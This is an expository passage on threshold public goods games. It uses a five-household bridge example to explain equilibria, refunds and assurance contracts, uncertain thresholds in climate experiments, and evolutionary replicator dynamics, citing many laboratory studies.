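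Whether people are playing chicken or the battle of the sexes depends on what an unneeded payment does to those who have already paid, so the step in the benefit doesn't settle it. Suppose there are two households, and one payment of 10 secures a benefit of 40 for each. If one household pays, it gets 30 and the other gets 40. If neither pays, both get nothing, and if both pay, both get 30. The second payment makes no difference to the household that has already paid, so this game fits neither type exactly. In the usual form of chicken, a player who gives way is better off if the other gives way too. That would be true here if the households split the bill when both paid, leaving each with 35. In the battle of the sexes, a clash leaves both players worse off than either outing would. That would be true here if two half-planned bridges got in each other's way and both households ended up with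 20.

### Free amounts and the struggle over shares

When households can choose how much to give, they have to settle the size of each share as well as who pays. Suppose each household can give any amount up to 20 towards the 30 that the bridge costs. *Success rates in simplified threshold public goods games* (Feige, 2015) shows that any split that adds up to exactly the required total is an equilibrium, provided that nobody gives more than the good is worth to them. For example, every household could give 6, two could give 15 each, or one could give 20 and another 10. There are 42,801 such splits in whole numbers.

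Everyone giving nothing is also an equilibrium, but only because no household can give more than 20. A household that could give 30 would build the bridge alone if nobody else gave anything, since it would still gain 10. Feige rules out this case by assuming that no player can reach the threshold without help.

All the splits give the group the same combined gain of 170 and differ only in how the households divide it, so every unit one household saves is a unit another has to pay. This gives each household a reason to appear stubborn. If four households convince the fifth that they will give 2.50 each and no more, the fifth does best to give the remaining 20, which still leaves it 20 ahead. An unfair split is therefore just as stable as an even one once everybody expects it.

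Households may fail to fund the bridge if they expect different splits. If three give 6 and the other two give 5, thinking that is enough, the total is 2 short and all five lose their money, although each wanted the bridge. According to Feige, players focus on the split that stands out most. Identical players would naturally choose equal shares, so each only has to decide whether to pay that share or nothing. But equal shares stand out less when some households are richer or use the bridge more.

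### Choosing in turn

So far the households have chosen without seeing anyone else's choice. If they instead decide one after another whether to make the fixed payment of 10, and each sees what the earlier ones did, we can work out the result by starting with the last household.

1. Household 5 pays only if exactly two others have paid.
2. Household 4 pays if exactly one other has paid, because household 5 will then complete the bridge. If two have already paid, it leaves the last payment to household 5.
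3. Household 3 pays if nobody has, because households 4 and 5 will then pay too. If anyone has paid, it can leave the rest to its successors.
4. Households 1 and 2 pay nothing, because the remaining three will build the bridge without them.

Each household pays only if the bridge needs a contribution from everyone who has yet to choose. The last three therefore pay and end up with 30 each, while the first two get 40. If everyone reasons this way, the order of choice decides who pays, and the bridge gets built. But household 3 has to pay 10 before the last two choose, trusting that both will see that paying is in their own interest.

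*Provision of Step-Level Public Goods* (Erev and Rapoport, 1990) supports the main prediction with an experiment that used the same numbers of players and contributors. Each player in a group of five chose whether to give up a sum of money, and the group needed at least three contributions. Groups whose members chose in turn, knowing all earlier choices, solved the dilemma significantly better than groups whose members chose privately and at the same time.

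In Erev and Rapoport's second experiment, groups did significantly better when players heard only about earlier refusals to contribute than when they heard only about earlier contributions. Ending the hope of free riding may have helped more than ending the fear of a wasted contribution. A player who hears of two refusals knows that the group needs everyone else to contribute, so there is nothing to gain from waiting for somebody else to do it. After hearing of two contributions, a player knows that a third will not be wasted, but can still hope that a later player will make it. The players may also have reacted to refusals and contributions for other reasons.

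When players can choose how much to give, moving first gives a player bargaining power. Suppose two people want something that costs 30 and is worth 25 to each. If the first gives 6, the second can give the remaining 24 and gain 1, or refuse and gain nothing. A player who cared only about money would accept. But in *Simultaneous and Sequential Contributions to Step-level Public Goods*, a two-player experiment that the economist Holger Rau presented, second movers often punished first movers who had given less than half of the required total. Pairs still provided the good more often and earned more when they moved in turn than when they moved simultaneously. The experiment also offered some pairs a second, higher step that self-interested players would not try to reach. These pairs contributed more, but they were no more likely to provide the good and they earned less.

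### Which equilibrium a group reaches

When players choose at the same time, Nash equilibrium identifies only the outcomes that would last if everybody expected them. Players can't tell from this which outcome to expect, and two reasonable ways of representing complete uncertainty about the others' choices lead to opposite decisions about whether to contribute.

If a household thinks each neighbour is equally likely to pay or not, paying brings the expected benefit of 15 worked out earlier, for a cost of 10. If it instead gives each total from zero to four payers a one in five chance, paying brings an expected benefit of only 8, so the household does better not to pay. The results differ because six pairs of neighbours can produce a total of two, but only one combination produces a total of zero. Middle totals are therefore more likely when the household is uncertain about each neighbour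 separately, while totals near zero or four become more likely when it suspects that all the neighbours will think alike.

Economists have tried to settle such questions with theories of equilibrium selection. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, whose 1988 book founded much of this work, discussed two criteria that can conflict. An equilibrium is payoff dominant if it gives every player more than the alternatives. It is risk dominant, roughly, if it is the better choice for someone unsure what the others will do.

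Feige's paper offers a way to measure that risk. Suppose the five households have settled on shares of 6, and each now chooses between paying 6 and paying nothing. A household that pays gains 34 if all four neighbours pay and loses 6 otherwise, so paying is worthwhile only if each neighbour pays with a probability above about 62%. Paying is therefore the better choice for only 38% of the possible probabilities, which makes the equilibrium without a bridge risk dominant. Feige takes the 38% as an estimate of how often players will settle on the equilibrium with a bridge. His calculation does not allow for a household giving extra to cover for a neighbour.

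Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme took another approach in their 1993 work on global games. They assumed that each player sees the payoffs with a small private error, and showed that under certain conditions only one equilibrium survives as the errors shrink. In simple cases, a player who is indifferent between paying and not paying treats every possible number of other contributors as equally likely, as the household with the expected benefit of 8 did. If the bridge needs all five payments, this approach therefore selects the equilibrium in which nobody pays.

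The method doesn't cover the bridge with k = 3. Bolle (2017), in *A Behavioral Theory of Equilibrium Selection*, explains that it requires each player's reason to contribute to grow stronger as others contribute. If only three payments are needed, a neighbour's payment can make one's own unnecessary. The method does apply to speculative attacks on a currency. These also need enough participants to succeed, but only those who join share the profit, so nobody can free ride.

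Bolle tested these theories on 432 participants in groups of four, with thresholds from one to four contributors. Each participant played 32 rounds, eight in a row at each threshold, in groups that changed every round. After each round they learned how many people had contributed, but not who. In two nearly symmetric treatments, every player's cost was 40% of their benefit, but both amounts were twice as large for two of the four players. One of these treatments reversed the situation, so that players earned money by acting and everybody suffered if too many acted. In the other two treatments, everyone's benefit was 20, and costs ranged from 4.5 to 6 in one and from 2 to 8 in the other.

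The clearest test was the game in which the threshold required all four players to contribute. About 75% of players contributed in the nearly symmetric treatments, and more than 90% did so when costs differed, although both risk dominance and global games select the equilibrium in which nobody contributes.

That rules out the pessimistic prediction for these games, but the groups didn't necessarily do well. If 75% of players contribute independently of one another, all four members of a group do so less than a third of the time. The chance that a given player's three partners all contribute is about 42%, barely enough to justify a cost of 40% of the benefit. Other experiments have had less encouraging results. Bolle cites one by Nick Feltovich and Philip Grossman, in which every member of a group of two to seven people had to contribute for the group to succeed. Without communication, only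 about a third of players contributed.

At lower thresholds the group also has to choose who contributes. Differences in cost helped, because the k players with the lowest costs contributed more often than the rest. When every player had the same ratio of cost to benefit, there was little sign that those with smaller absolute costs contributed more often, except when everyone was needed.

Harsanyi and Selten's full theory fitted players' decisions better than risk dominance did. For identical players, it considers only equilibria in which everyone follows the same rule. In these games, it selects everyone contributing when all four players are needed. At lower thresholds, it usually selects an equilibrium in which each player contributes with the same probability. Bolle estimates that about 40% of decisions in the nearly symmetric treatments fitted the theory.

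His own explanation is that players do not all follow the same equilibrium because they have different views of how the game should be played. His model sorts players into those who always contribute, those who never do, those who aim for the equilibrium with the highest total earnings, and those who aim for the best one in which everybody behaves alike. The last group was the largest, at roughly half to two thirds of players, while the unconditional contributors and non-contributors were small minorities. In the nearly symmetric treatments, the estimated share of players who never contributed fell from 20% in the first half of the session to 7% in the second, while the share who followed the best equal-treatment equilibrium rose from 22% to 41%.

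This model fits most of the data, but it has many parameters that can be adjusted to do so. Bolle estimates seven for each set of results from the nearly symmetric treatments and ten for each set from the two treatments with unequal costs. The difference comes from the parameter for how much players like or dislike contributing as such. All players share one value in the nearly symmetric treatments, but each of the four types of player has its own when costs are unequal. Most of the estimates for the unequal-cost treatments imply that players disliked contributing more than the monetary cost alone would explain, and Bolle suggests that people's preferences depend on their role in the game. The model therefore describes behaviour in these games better than it would forecast behaviour in a new one. The high contribution rate when everyone was needed is a firmer result because it doesn't depend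 on any of these estimates.

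## Refunds, imposed thresholds and unknown thresholds

A household that pays for the bridge loses its 10 if too few neighbours join in, unless the organiser has promised refunds. Organisers can also create a threshold by refusing to go ahead below a minimum, and sometimes they have to collect money before anybody knows how much the project needs. These arrangements change how likely a contributor is to be pivotal, or what they lose when their payment isn't needed.

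### How a refund changes the incentives

Suppose the five households get their money back if fewer than three of them pay. The refund removes the fear of a wasted payment, but households are still tempted to free ride, because a household that pays is 10 worse off if three or four neighbours would have built the bridge without it.

The refund therefore helps most when people are pessimistic. Without a refund, a household that thinks each neighbour is 10% likely to pay does better to keep its money. With a refund, it gains about 1.4 on average by paying, because it nearly always gets its 10 back and occasionally secures the bridge. A household that thinks each neighbour is 90% likely to pay would lose about 8 on average by paying, with or without the refund.

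Palfrey and Rosenthal compared fixed payments with and without a refund. When players don't randomise, every equilibrium without a refund is also an equilibrium with one, and the refund adds others. In the bridge game it adds five, in each of which a single household pays. That household gets its money back, so it would gain nothing by not paying. A second household would gain nothing by paying too, because two payments are still too few. The bridge isn't built in any of these five equilibria, so having more equilibria is not in itself an advantage.

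The refund looks better when players randomise. Palfrey and Rosenthal found that for every such equilibrium without a refund, there is one with a refund in which the expected number of contributors is higher. Without a refund, the bridge game has two randomised equilibria in which all five households pay with the same probability, about 29% in one and 71% in the other. The bridge goes ahead about 14% of the time in the first and 86% in the second. With a refund, the low-probability equilibrium disappears and there is only one, in which each household pays with a probability of about 73% and the bridge goes ahead 87% of the time.

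Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman made a stronger case for refunds in 1989, for games in which players choose how much to give. These games also have equilibria in which the group fails. Suppose the bridge costs 30, and each of the five households can give up to 20 but offers 2. No household can close the gap alone, because its 20 plus the other four offers adds up to only 28. Everyone gets their 2 back, and nobody gains by changing their offer.

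Bagnoli and Lipman ruled out such failures with a stricter definition of equilibrium, which Cadsby and Maynes (1999) summarise in *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions*. Players first drop any choice that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, such as offering more than the bridge is worth to them. Each remaining choice must then still be best if the other players occasionally make small mistakes. A household that offers 2 fails this test, because an offer of 12 would be refunded if the group fell short and would secure the bridge if a neighbour offered far more than intended. The only outcomes that pass are those in which the group raises exactly the required total. Without a refund the argument does not hold, because the household would lose the larger offer every time its neighbours made no mistake.

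### What groups do when they can get their money back

*The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems* reports that, without refunds, groups whose members could not talk to one another had too few contributors 35% of the time. Slightly more than half of the groups that succeeded had too many, so fewer than a third of all these groups had exactly the required number. A refund protects contributors when a group falls short, but it does nothing about the wasted payments when a group has more contributors than it needs.

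Cadsby and Maynes ran 45 sessions with ten business and economics students in each. Players started each round with ten tokens, and the group needed 25, 50 or 75, depending on the session. If the group succeeded, each player received a reward, which also varied between sessions. In some sessions players could give any amount, and in others they had to give all ten tokens or none. Some sessions had a refund. Most lasted 25 rounds. The table covers the 25-round sessions with a threshold of 50 and free amounts, for the rewards that Cadsby and Maynes tried both with and without a refund. It lists each session without a refund separately.

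| Reward to each player | Average total in the last five rounds, no refund | Successful rounds out of 25, no refund | Average total in the last five rounds, refund | Successful rounds out of 25, refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 0.3; 0.0 | 0; 0 | 49.2 | 7 |
| 11 | 33.0; 10.4; 31.9 | 2; 1; 6 | 48.2 | 5 |
| 20 | 48.0; 7.0 | 9; 1 | 53.4 | 11 |
| 30 | 5.7; 50.9 | 1; 11 | 50.3 | 15 |

Without a refund, both groups with the smallest reward had almost entirely stopped contributing by the end, although the reward was 7.5 and an equal share of the threshold was five tokens. With a refund, contributions did not collapse in any group in the table, but the group with the smallest reward still missed the threshold in 18 of its 25 rounds. By the end, it was typically missing by about one token.

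Cadsby and Maynes explain both patterns by how players respond to one another's attempts to give less, which occur with or without a refund. Without a refund, these attempts lead other players to cut their own contributions to zero for fear of losing money. With a refund, the others don't have that fear, so they keep contributing, and the total hovers just below the threshold. This partly supports Bagnoli and Lipman's argument, because refunds kept groups away from the equilibrium in which nobody gives, but they did not reliably get groups to the threshold. Across the ten 25-round sessions with a refund in which players could choose how much to give, groups succeeded in 78 of 250 rounds.

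The refund made the most difference when players had the most to lose. At a threshold of 75, the three groups without a refund averaged between 2 and 31 tokens in the last five rounds, while the four groups with one averaged between 66 and 76. At a threshold of 25, the refund made no significant difference. It also helped when players had to give all or nothing. With a reward of 30 and a threshold of 50, one such group without a refund succeeded once and another succeeded twice, while a third group, which had a refund, succeeded ten times. Most combinations of rules had only one or two sessions, and groups under identical rules could differ greatly. Of the two groups in the table with a reward of 30 and no refund, one succeeded 11 times and the other once. Two members of the less successful group gave nothing or almost nothing throughout.

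The case for efficient provision is weaker still for goods that come in several units, where a group must decide how many to buy as well as who pays. In *Voluntary provision of public goods*, Bagnoli, Ben-David and McKee tested a theory that predicts an outcome no subgroup could improve on by funding the good on its own, but their players did not consistently reach that outcome.

### The step return

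Two studies seemed to give conflicting results on whether a higher threshold makes a group less likely to succeed. Ramzi Suleiman and Amnon Rapoport found in 1992 that it did. In a 1989 study, Mark Isaac, David Schmidtz and James Walker tested groups of four with thresholds of 108, 216 and 248. Without a refund, the threshold made no difference in the later rounds. With a refund, groups did much better at the middle threshold than at the lowest, and better still at the highest.

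Cadsby and Maynes noticed that both experiments had changed the net reward along with the threshold. The net reward is what a player gains from a successful project after paying an equal share of the threshold. Suleiman and Rapoport kept the reward fixed, so the net reward fell as the threshold rose. Isaac and colleagues paid each player 0.3 times the group's total, so the net reward rose with the threshold, from 5.4 to 10.8 and then to 12.4. Cadsby and Maynes varied the two separately. At a given net reward, a higher threshold reduced contributions relative to the threshold, but only when there was no refund.

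Rachel Croson and Melanie Marks proposed another measure, the step return, in their 2000 meta-analysis of earlier threshold experiments. It is the group's total benefit from the good divided by the threshold, or n × b / T. For the bridge it is 5 × 40 / 30, or about 6.7, so the households get about 6.7 units of benefit for each unit of money they need to raise. Players gave more when the step return was higher, both in the earlier experiments and in Croson and Marks's own experiment with low, medium and high step returns. Kas and colleagues report that the meta-analysis found no effect of differences between the players. The typical success rate in these experiments was only about 40% to 60%.

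The step return gives a simpler explanation of the results without refunds. Isaac and colleagues' design had a step return of 4 × 0.3, or 1.2, at all three thresholds, and contributions did not respond to the threshold. In Suleiman and Rapoport's design, the step return and the success rate both fell as the threshold rose. The step return also fell in Cadsby and Maynes's comparisons, where rewards of 5, 7.5 and 10 at thresholds of 25, 50 and 75 all left a net reward of 2.5 but gave step returns of 2, 1.5 and 1.3. The apparent effect of a higher threshold may therefore be the effect of a lower return on each token.

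With a refund, the net reward predicts groups' behavior better than the step return does. When contributions were refundable, Isaac and colleagues' groups did better at higher thresholds even though the step return was unchanged, and Cadsby and Maynes's groups gave as large a share of the target at high thresholds as at low ones even though the step return was lower. This makes sense if the step return matters mainly to people who might lose their money, since people who are sure of a refund have less reason to consider how much they are risking for each unit of benefit.

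### Surplus money and all-or-nothing fundraising

Organisers also need a rule for contributions above the threshold. *Alternative Rebate Rules in the Provision of a Threshold Public Good* compares three. The organiser can discard the surplus, return it to the contributors in proportion to what each gave, or use it to provide more of the good. Under the proportional rule, a fourth payment for the bridge creates a surplus of 10, and each of the four payers gets 2.50 back.

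The table shows how much a household gains or loses by paying. The third column combines a refund with a proportional rebate of any surplus. The last column combines a refund with a bonus, so if the project fails, each household that paid gets back its 10 plus 2 more.

| Other households that pay | No refund | Refund | Refund and rebate | Refund and bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
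| 1 | −10 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| 2 | +30 | +30 | +30 | +30 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | −7.50 | −10 |
| 4 | −10 | −10 | −6 | −10 |

The rebate reduces a household's loss from an unneeded payment but does not eliminate it, because the household shares the rebate with the other payers. The household would therefore still rather let its neighbours pay.

People can also learn to avoid a surplus. In the recycling task of *Avatar Exposure and Strategic Coordination in Virtual Reality*, 94 pairs tried to reach a joint threshold. Some pairs had briefly met as avatars beforehand, without talking. These pairs threw away more items unsorted than the others but still earned more, because they wasted less effort beyond the threshold.

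An assurance contract is a promise to collect money only if pledges reach a target. *Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a filmmaker who needs $20,000 for a documentary. If the target is 400 pledges of $50, nobody loses $50 when too few people pledge. All-or-nothing crowdfunding works on this principle, although many campaigns also give backers something that other people don't get, such as a copy of the product. These rewards give people a reason to pay even if they expect the campaign to succeed without them, and they make the good less public.

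In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed adding a bonus to the refund, an arrangement he called a dominant assurance contract. If the bridge needs all five households, a household that pays gains 2 when any of the others refuses and 30 when none does, so paying is dominant. If the bridge needs only three, a household that expects failure has no reason to hold back once there is a bonus, but one that expects three others to pay still does better to keep its money. The organiser has to fund the bonus, and would normally recover the money by charging a little more when the project succeeds.

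A bonus can also signal a project's quality. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (2026) describes a 2025 crowdfunding experiment by Cason and colleagues that studied this. Two inventors sought money from two investors, and only the inventors knew whether their inventions were good. If just one investor put $1 into an invention, the project failed and that investor got the $1 back, sometimes with a $1 bonus. Bad inventions were more likely to fail, so an inventor with a bad one had more to lose by promising a bonus. To separate the effect of this signal from that of the bonus itself, Cason and colleagues let inventors choose whether to offer a bonus in one condition and assigned bonuses at random in another. These were private investments rather than contributions to a public good, but a charity's donors may be similarly unsure whether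 a project is worth funding.

*Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts* extends the idea from money to opinions. People may be afraid to voice an unpopular view alone, because opponents can concentrate retaliation on whoever speaks first. Under a social assurance contract, a person's view becomes public only if enough others hold it too.

### Setting a threshold on purpose

The organiser of an assurance contract chooses the target, which need not equal the cost of the smallest useful project. Some thresholds are entirely artificial. Many committees, for example, may not take decisions without a quorum, even if the members present would be able to. Myatt and Wallace (2005), in *Production Targets and Free Disposal in the Private Provision of Public Goods*, ask when it is worthwhile to discard output that falls short of such a threshold.

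Suppose the five households want street lamps, and each can pay 10 for one lamp. The first lamp is worth 18 to every household, the second adds 8, and the third, fourth and fifth add 6, 4 and 2.

| Lamps | Benefit to each household | Combined gain of the group | One household's benefit minus the cost of all lamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 80 | 8 |
| 2 | 26 | 110 | 6 |
| 3 | 32 | 130 | 2 |
| 4 | 36 | 140 | −4 |
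| 5 | 38 | 140 | −12 |

Without a threshold, the households buy one lamp, because a second would cost 10 and be worth only 8 to the household that paid for it. Suppose the organiser announces that there will be no lamps unless at least four households pay. Four households paying is then an equilibrium, because any of them that dropped out would save 10 and lose 36. Nobody paying is also an equilibrium, and the households may get stuck in it.

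Myatt and Wallace use a model to work out which is more likely. One randomly chosen player at a time reconsiders, usually picking whatever pays best given what the others are doing but sometimes picking something else. If players rarely pick something else, the group spends nearly all its time in the state with the highest value of one player's benefit minus everyone's costs, shown in the last column of the table. With no lamps this value is 0. When the target is four, one to three payments are worthless and the best value with any lamps is −4, so the group ends up with none. When the target is three, the best value is 2, and the group ends up with three lamps and a gain of 130 instead of 80. The best target is therefore the most valuable project that would be worthwhile for one person who bore all the costs and received only their own share of the benefit.

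Their other main result is that an organiser should either leave output alone or damage it as much as possible, rather than, say, switch a single lamp off every other night. Damaging an outcome hurts the group whenever that outcome occurs, but it also makes the outcome rarer. If a little damage to the one-lamp outcome helps, more damage helps even more, because the group ends up with one lamp less often and so suffers less from the damage.

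Such a rule has to be believable. If only two households pay for lamps, buying two would leave everybody better off than buying none, so households that expect the organiser to relent have no reason to take the target seriously. Myatt and Wallace cite Bengt Holmström's 1982 argument that a team's threat to destroy its own output isn't credible and that the team needs an outsider to enforce it.

Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran (2010), in *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods*, tested imposed thresholds in a public goods game that participants played once. Across a range of threshold levels and refund rates, groups often failed to coordinate, and the thresholds were ineffective at best and often made matters worse. Rauchdobler and colleagues also let participants decide in a referendum whether to adopt a threshold. A yes vote might signal that a person intends to contribute, and people might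 feel bound by a rule they had approved. The experiment produced evidence of both effects, but they were too weak to make thresholds significantly more efficient.

This does not directly contradict Myatt and Wallace, because their result describes a group that has had a long time to adjust. It does suggest that a threshold may not work the first time people meet it, as it would have to in a one-off appeal. Participants in the pollution game of Kas and colleagues cooperated more under a threshold rule than under a linear one, but the threshold rule also increased some payoffs. A group that dumped 45 tokens would have paid $90 million under the linear rule and nothing under the threshold rule. The game is therefore not a counterexample, because an organiser who can only throw output away cannot offer that reward.

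The order in which a group faces its thresholds also seems to matter. In *One Step at a Time*, Asher, Casaburi and colleagues (2008) put people in groups of four and gave each person 25 points per round. Each point contributed returned 0.4 points to every member if the group reached that round's threshold, and nothing otherwise. Over ten rounds, the threshold rose from 10 to 100 for some groups, fell from 100 to 10 for others, and stayed at 55 for the rest. When the threshold was 60, nearly 60% of groups with rising thresholds reached it, compared with 10% of groups with falling thresholds.

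Asher and colleagues suggest that early successes build trust and early failures destroy it. The difference in earnings faded with experience. Participants played three such sequences in new groups, and it was large in the first, smaller in the second and slightly reversed in the third. Every sequence included thresholds, so the experiment shows that starting with a low threshold is better than starting with a high one, but not that having a threshold is better than having none.

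### When nobody knows the threshold

Organisers can also face an unknown threshold. *Discrete Public Goods under Threshold Uncertainty* (McBride, 2004) gives the example of residents who want a traffic signal but don't know how many requests it will take to persuade City Hall. Uncertainty changes the chance that a contributor is pivotal. If three people pay for the bridge and it is known to need three payments, each of them is certain to be pivotal. If the number needed is uncertain, each is pivotal only if it turns out to be exactly three.

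Suppose the bridge will need two payments with a probability of 30%, three with 40% and four with 30%, and the households must pay before they find out. Everything else is as before, without a refund. A third payer then has a 40% chance of being pivotal, a fourth has 30%, and a fifth has none. What the households do depends on how much they value the bridge:

- If it is worth 40 to each household, a third payment brings its payer 16 on average and a fourth brings 12. Both are worth the cost of 10, so the households can settle on four payers, and the bridge is certain to go ahead.
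- If it is worth 30, a third payment brings 12 and a fourth only 9. Three households pay, and the bridge goes ahead with a probability of 70%.
- If it is worth 20, even the third payment brings only 8, and nobody pays.

If the households knew that the bridge needed three payments, three payers would be an equilibrium at all three values. Uncertainty therefore increases contributions when the good is very valuable and reduces them when it is not. This is McBride's main theoretical result, which he proves for a large class of probability distributions. When the good is worth a lot compared with the cost, people will pay for a modest chance of making the difference, and a wider range of possible thresholds gives more people such a chance. When it is worth little, people need a high chance of making the difference, and uncertainty makes each person's chance too low.

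A refund would let three households agree to pay for even the least valuable bridge, which has a value of 20. A third payer would have a 40% chance of gaining 10, a 30% chance of losing 10 because the bridge needed only two payments, and a 30% chance of getting the money back, for an average gain of 1.

McBride also ran an experiment, the first to vary both the uncertainty and the value of the good. Contributions usually but not always differed between treatments in the direction he predicted. He also asked players how many others they expected to contribute, and used their answers to work out how likely each thought they were to be pivotal. Players who thought this more likely contributed more often, but they did not follow the rule of contributing whenever the expected benefit exceeded the cost.

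Most of the earlier experiments that McBride reviews found that uncertainty about the threshold lowers contributions. But in a 2001 study by Suleiman, David Budescu and Rapoport, uncertainty could increase contributions when the average threshold was low and reduced them when it was high.

### How much uncertainty a group can bear

Researchers have studied uncertain thresholds most closely for climate change, where no refund is possible because a country cannot recover what it has spent on cutting emissions. Countries don't know how much warming would trigger a catastrophe, or how bad it would be. Barrett (2012), in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, argues that only uncertainty about the threshold matters much. If a catastrophe would cost either 10 or 20, a country that cares about the average can treat the cost as 15 and still has a clear threshold to avoid. If the threshold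 could be anywhere in a wide range, each country's own cut reduces the risk only slightly, and countries again gain by free riding. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found in the laboratory that groups almost always cooperated to avoid a catastrophe when they knew its threshold, even if they were unsure how much damage it would do, but that cooperation collapsed when they were unsure where the threshold was.

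Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how much uncertainty about the threshold it takes to undermine cooperation. They put 500 students in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought returned €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, every member lost €15. The threshold was 150 chips in one treatment. In the others, a computerised wheel drew it from a range centred on 150, with every value equally likely. Players announced non-binding pledges before they bought.

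A group could buy at most 100 cheap chips, so it needed expensive ones to be safe. An expensive chip cost its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the range of possible thresholds was ten chips wide, each additional chip within it cut the risk of losing €15 by ten percentage points, a benefit worth €1.50 to the buyer. If the range was 20 chips wide, it cut the risk by five points, worth €0.75. The benefit equalled the cost when the range was 15 / 0.95, or about 15.8, chips wide. With a narrower range, buying enough chips to be safe was an equilibrium, but with a wider one, each player did best to buy nothing.

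| Range of possible thresholds | Value to the buyer of the cut in risk from one more chip | Groups that avoided catastrophe, out of ten | Players who contributed at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | – | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 for certain, 6 with a chance of at least 30% | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0, though one cut the risk by 7% | 18% |

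Behaviour changed sharply where the theory had predicted. Contributions in the three wide-range treatments did not fall to zero, because the chips were so cheap. In the widest range, most players bought either no chips or ten, and only two bought all 20.

Narrowing the threshold range from 100 chips to 20 did not save any group, whereas narrowing it from 20 to 10 made success possible. Research on early warning signs of climate tipping points may therefore have no effect on cooperation until it becomes very precise, and Barrett and Dannenberg point out that warnings tend to come late. Where uncertainty stays large, they recommend enforcement, such as the trade restrictions that helped the Montreal Protocol protect the ozone layer.

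*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews these experiments and reports that groups facing an uncertain threshold cooperate more than groups facing no threshold, though often too little to avoid the catastrophe.

In Barrett and Dannenberg's games, players knew the odds of each possible threshold. Economists call a threshold ambiguous when players don't know these odds. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2011) found that uncertainty about the threshold generally made groups less successful, and that the harm was greatest when the threshold was ambiguous. Groups did better when some members made early and credible commitments. In Kas and colleagues' second pollution experiment, however, cooperation stayed high even though participants could not be sure how much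 each of them needed to do. Group size may explain part of the difference. Kas and colleagues used groups of three, in which one cautious player can cover much of the uncertain range alone, whereas Barrett and Dannenberg's groups had ten members and needed most of them to be cautious.

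## How contributing spreads or dies out in a large mixed population

The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment could work out what one more chip was worth to them. Players in evolutionary models don't need to, because strategies that earn more become more common. Biologists use these models to find out whether contributing survives in a population that starts with few contributors or with many, which a list of Nash equilibria doesn't show.

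### The evolutionary set-up

Suppose there are a huge number of households instead of five. A share p of them are contributors, which always pay, and the rest are non-contributors, which never do. The households repeatedly form random groups of five, and each group plays the bridge game. Because the groups form at random, each of a household's four groupmates is a contributor with probability p, whether or not the household itself contributes. Biologists call such a population well mixed.

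*Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (Hauert and McAvoy, 2024) describes two ways a successful strategy can spread. In genetic evolution, individuals with higher payoffs have more offspring, which inherit their parent's strategy. In cultural evolution, people compare their payoff with someone else's and tend to adopt the strategy that earned more.

Károlyi and Scheuring, in *Cooperation in public goods game does not require assortment*, give an exact rule for imitation. Two random households compare what they have just earned in their separate groups. One copies the other with probability ½ + (s/2) × (d/D), where d is how much more the other household earned, D is the largest possible difference, and s, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly people respond to payoffs. In the bridge game, D is 50, the gap between a non-contributor with a bridge (40) and a contributor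 without one (−10). Suppose s is 0.6 and a non-contributor without a bridge is compared with a contributor who has one. The contributor earned 30 more, so the non-contributor starts contributing with probability 0.5 + 0.3 × 30/50, or 68%.

Over a great many such meetings the luck evens out, and the share of contributors follows the replicator equation:

dp/dt = p × (1 − p) × (average payoff of contributors − average payoff of non-contributors)

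The left-hand side is the rate at which p changes. The payoff difference on the right is the advantage of contributing, so p rises when it is positive and falls when it is negative. The product p × (1 − p) reflects how often a contributor and a non-contributor meet. It is largest when the two types are equally common. It is zero when one type is missing, because there is then no one of the other type to copy, so change stops at p = 0 and at p = 1. A rest point is a value of p at which change stops, and it is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance.

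In the linear game, each contribution of 10 returns 8 to the contributor, so the advantage of contributing is 8 − 10 = −2 at every value of p. The number of contributors per non-contributor shrinks by the same percentage in every unit of time, so the fall from 99% to 50% takes as long as the fall from 50% to 1%. Only p = 0 is stable, so a population in which nearly everybody contributes and earns almost 30 ends up with no contributors and no benefit.

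### Why only pivotal groups count

With a threshold, the advantage of contributing changes with p. It takes three steps to derive it.

1. A contributor gets the benefit b if at least k − 1 of its n − 1 groupmates contribute, because its own payment supplies the last one needed. It pays c either way.
2. A non-contributor gets b if at least k of its groupmates contribute.
3. In groups where k or more groupmates contribute, both types get b, so these groups cancel out when we subtract. Only the groups with exactly k − 1 contributing groupmates are left.

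The advantage of contributing is therefore b × (the chance that exactly k − 1 of the other n − 1 members contribute) − c. De Jaegher (2020), in *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games*, calls this chance the pivot probability. Its formula is

C(n − 1, k − 1) × p^(k − 1) × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to pick k − 1 people out of n − 1. For the bridge there are six ways to pick two groupmates out of four, so the pivot probability is 6p²(1 − p)². This is the calculation that a single household made when it guessed how likely its neighbours were to pay, except that p is now a fact about the population and nobody needs to know it.

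| Share of contributors | Chance that exactly two of four groupmates contribute | Average advantage of contributing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | −10.0 |
| 10% | 4.9% | −8.1 |
| 20% | 15.4% | −3.9 |
| 30% | 26.5% | +0.6 |
| 40% | 34.6% | +3.8 |
| 50% | 37.5% | +5.0 |
| 60% | 34.6% | +3.8 |
| 70% | 26.5% | +0.6 |
| 80% | 15.4% | −3.9 |
| 90% | 4.9% | −8.1 |
| 100% | 0% | −10.0 |

Plotted against p, the middle column forms a hump that peaks at p = (k − 1)/(n − 1), which is 2/4 here. It is low at both ends because most households have no contributing groupmates or only one when contributors are rare, and three or four when contributors are common.

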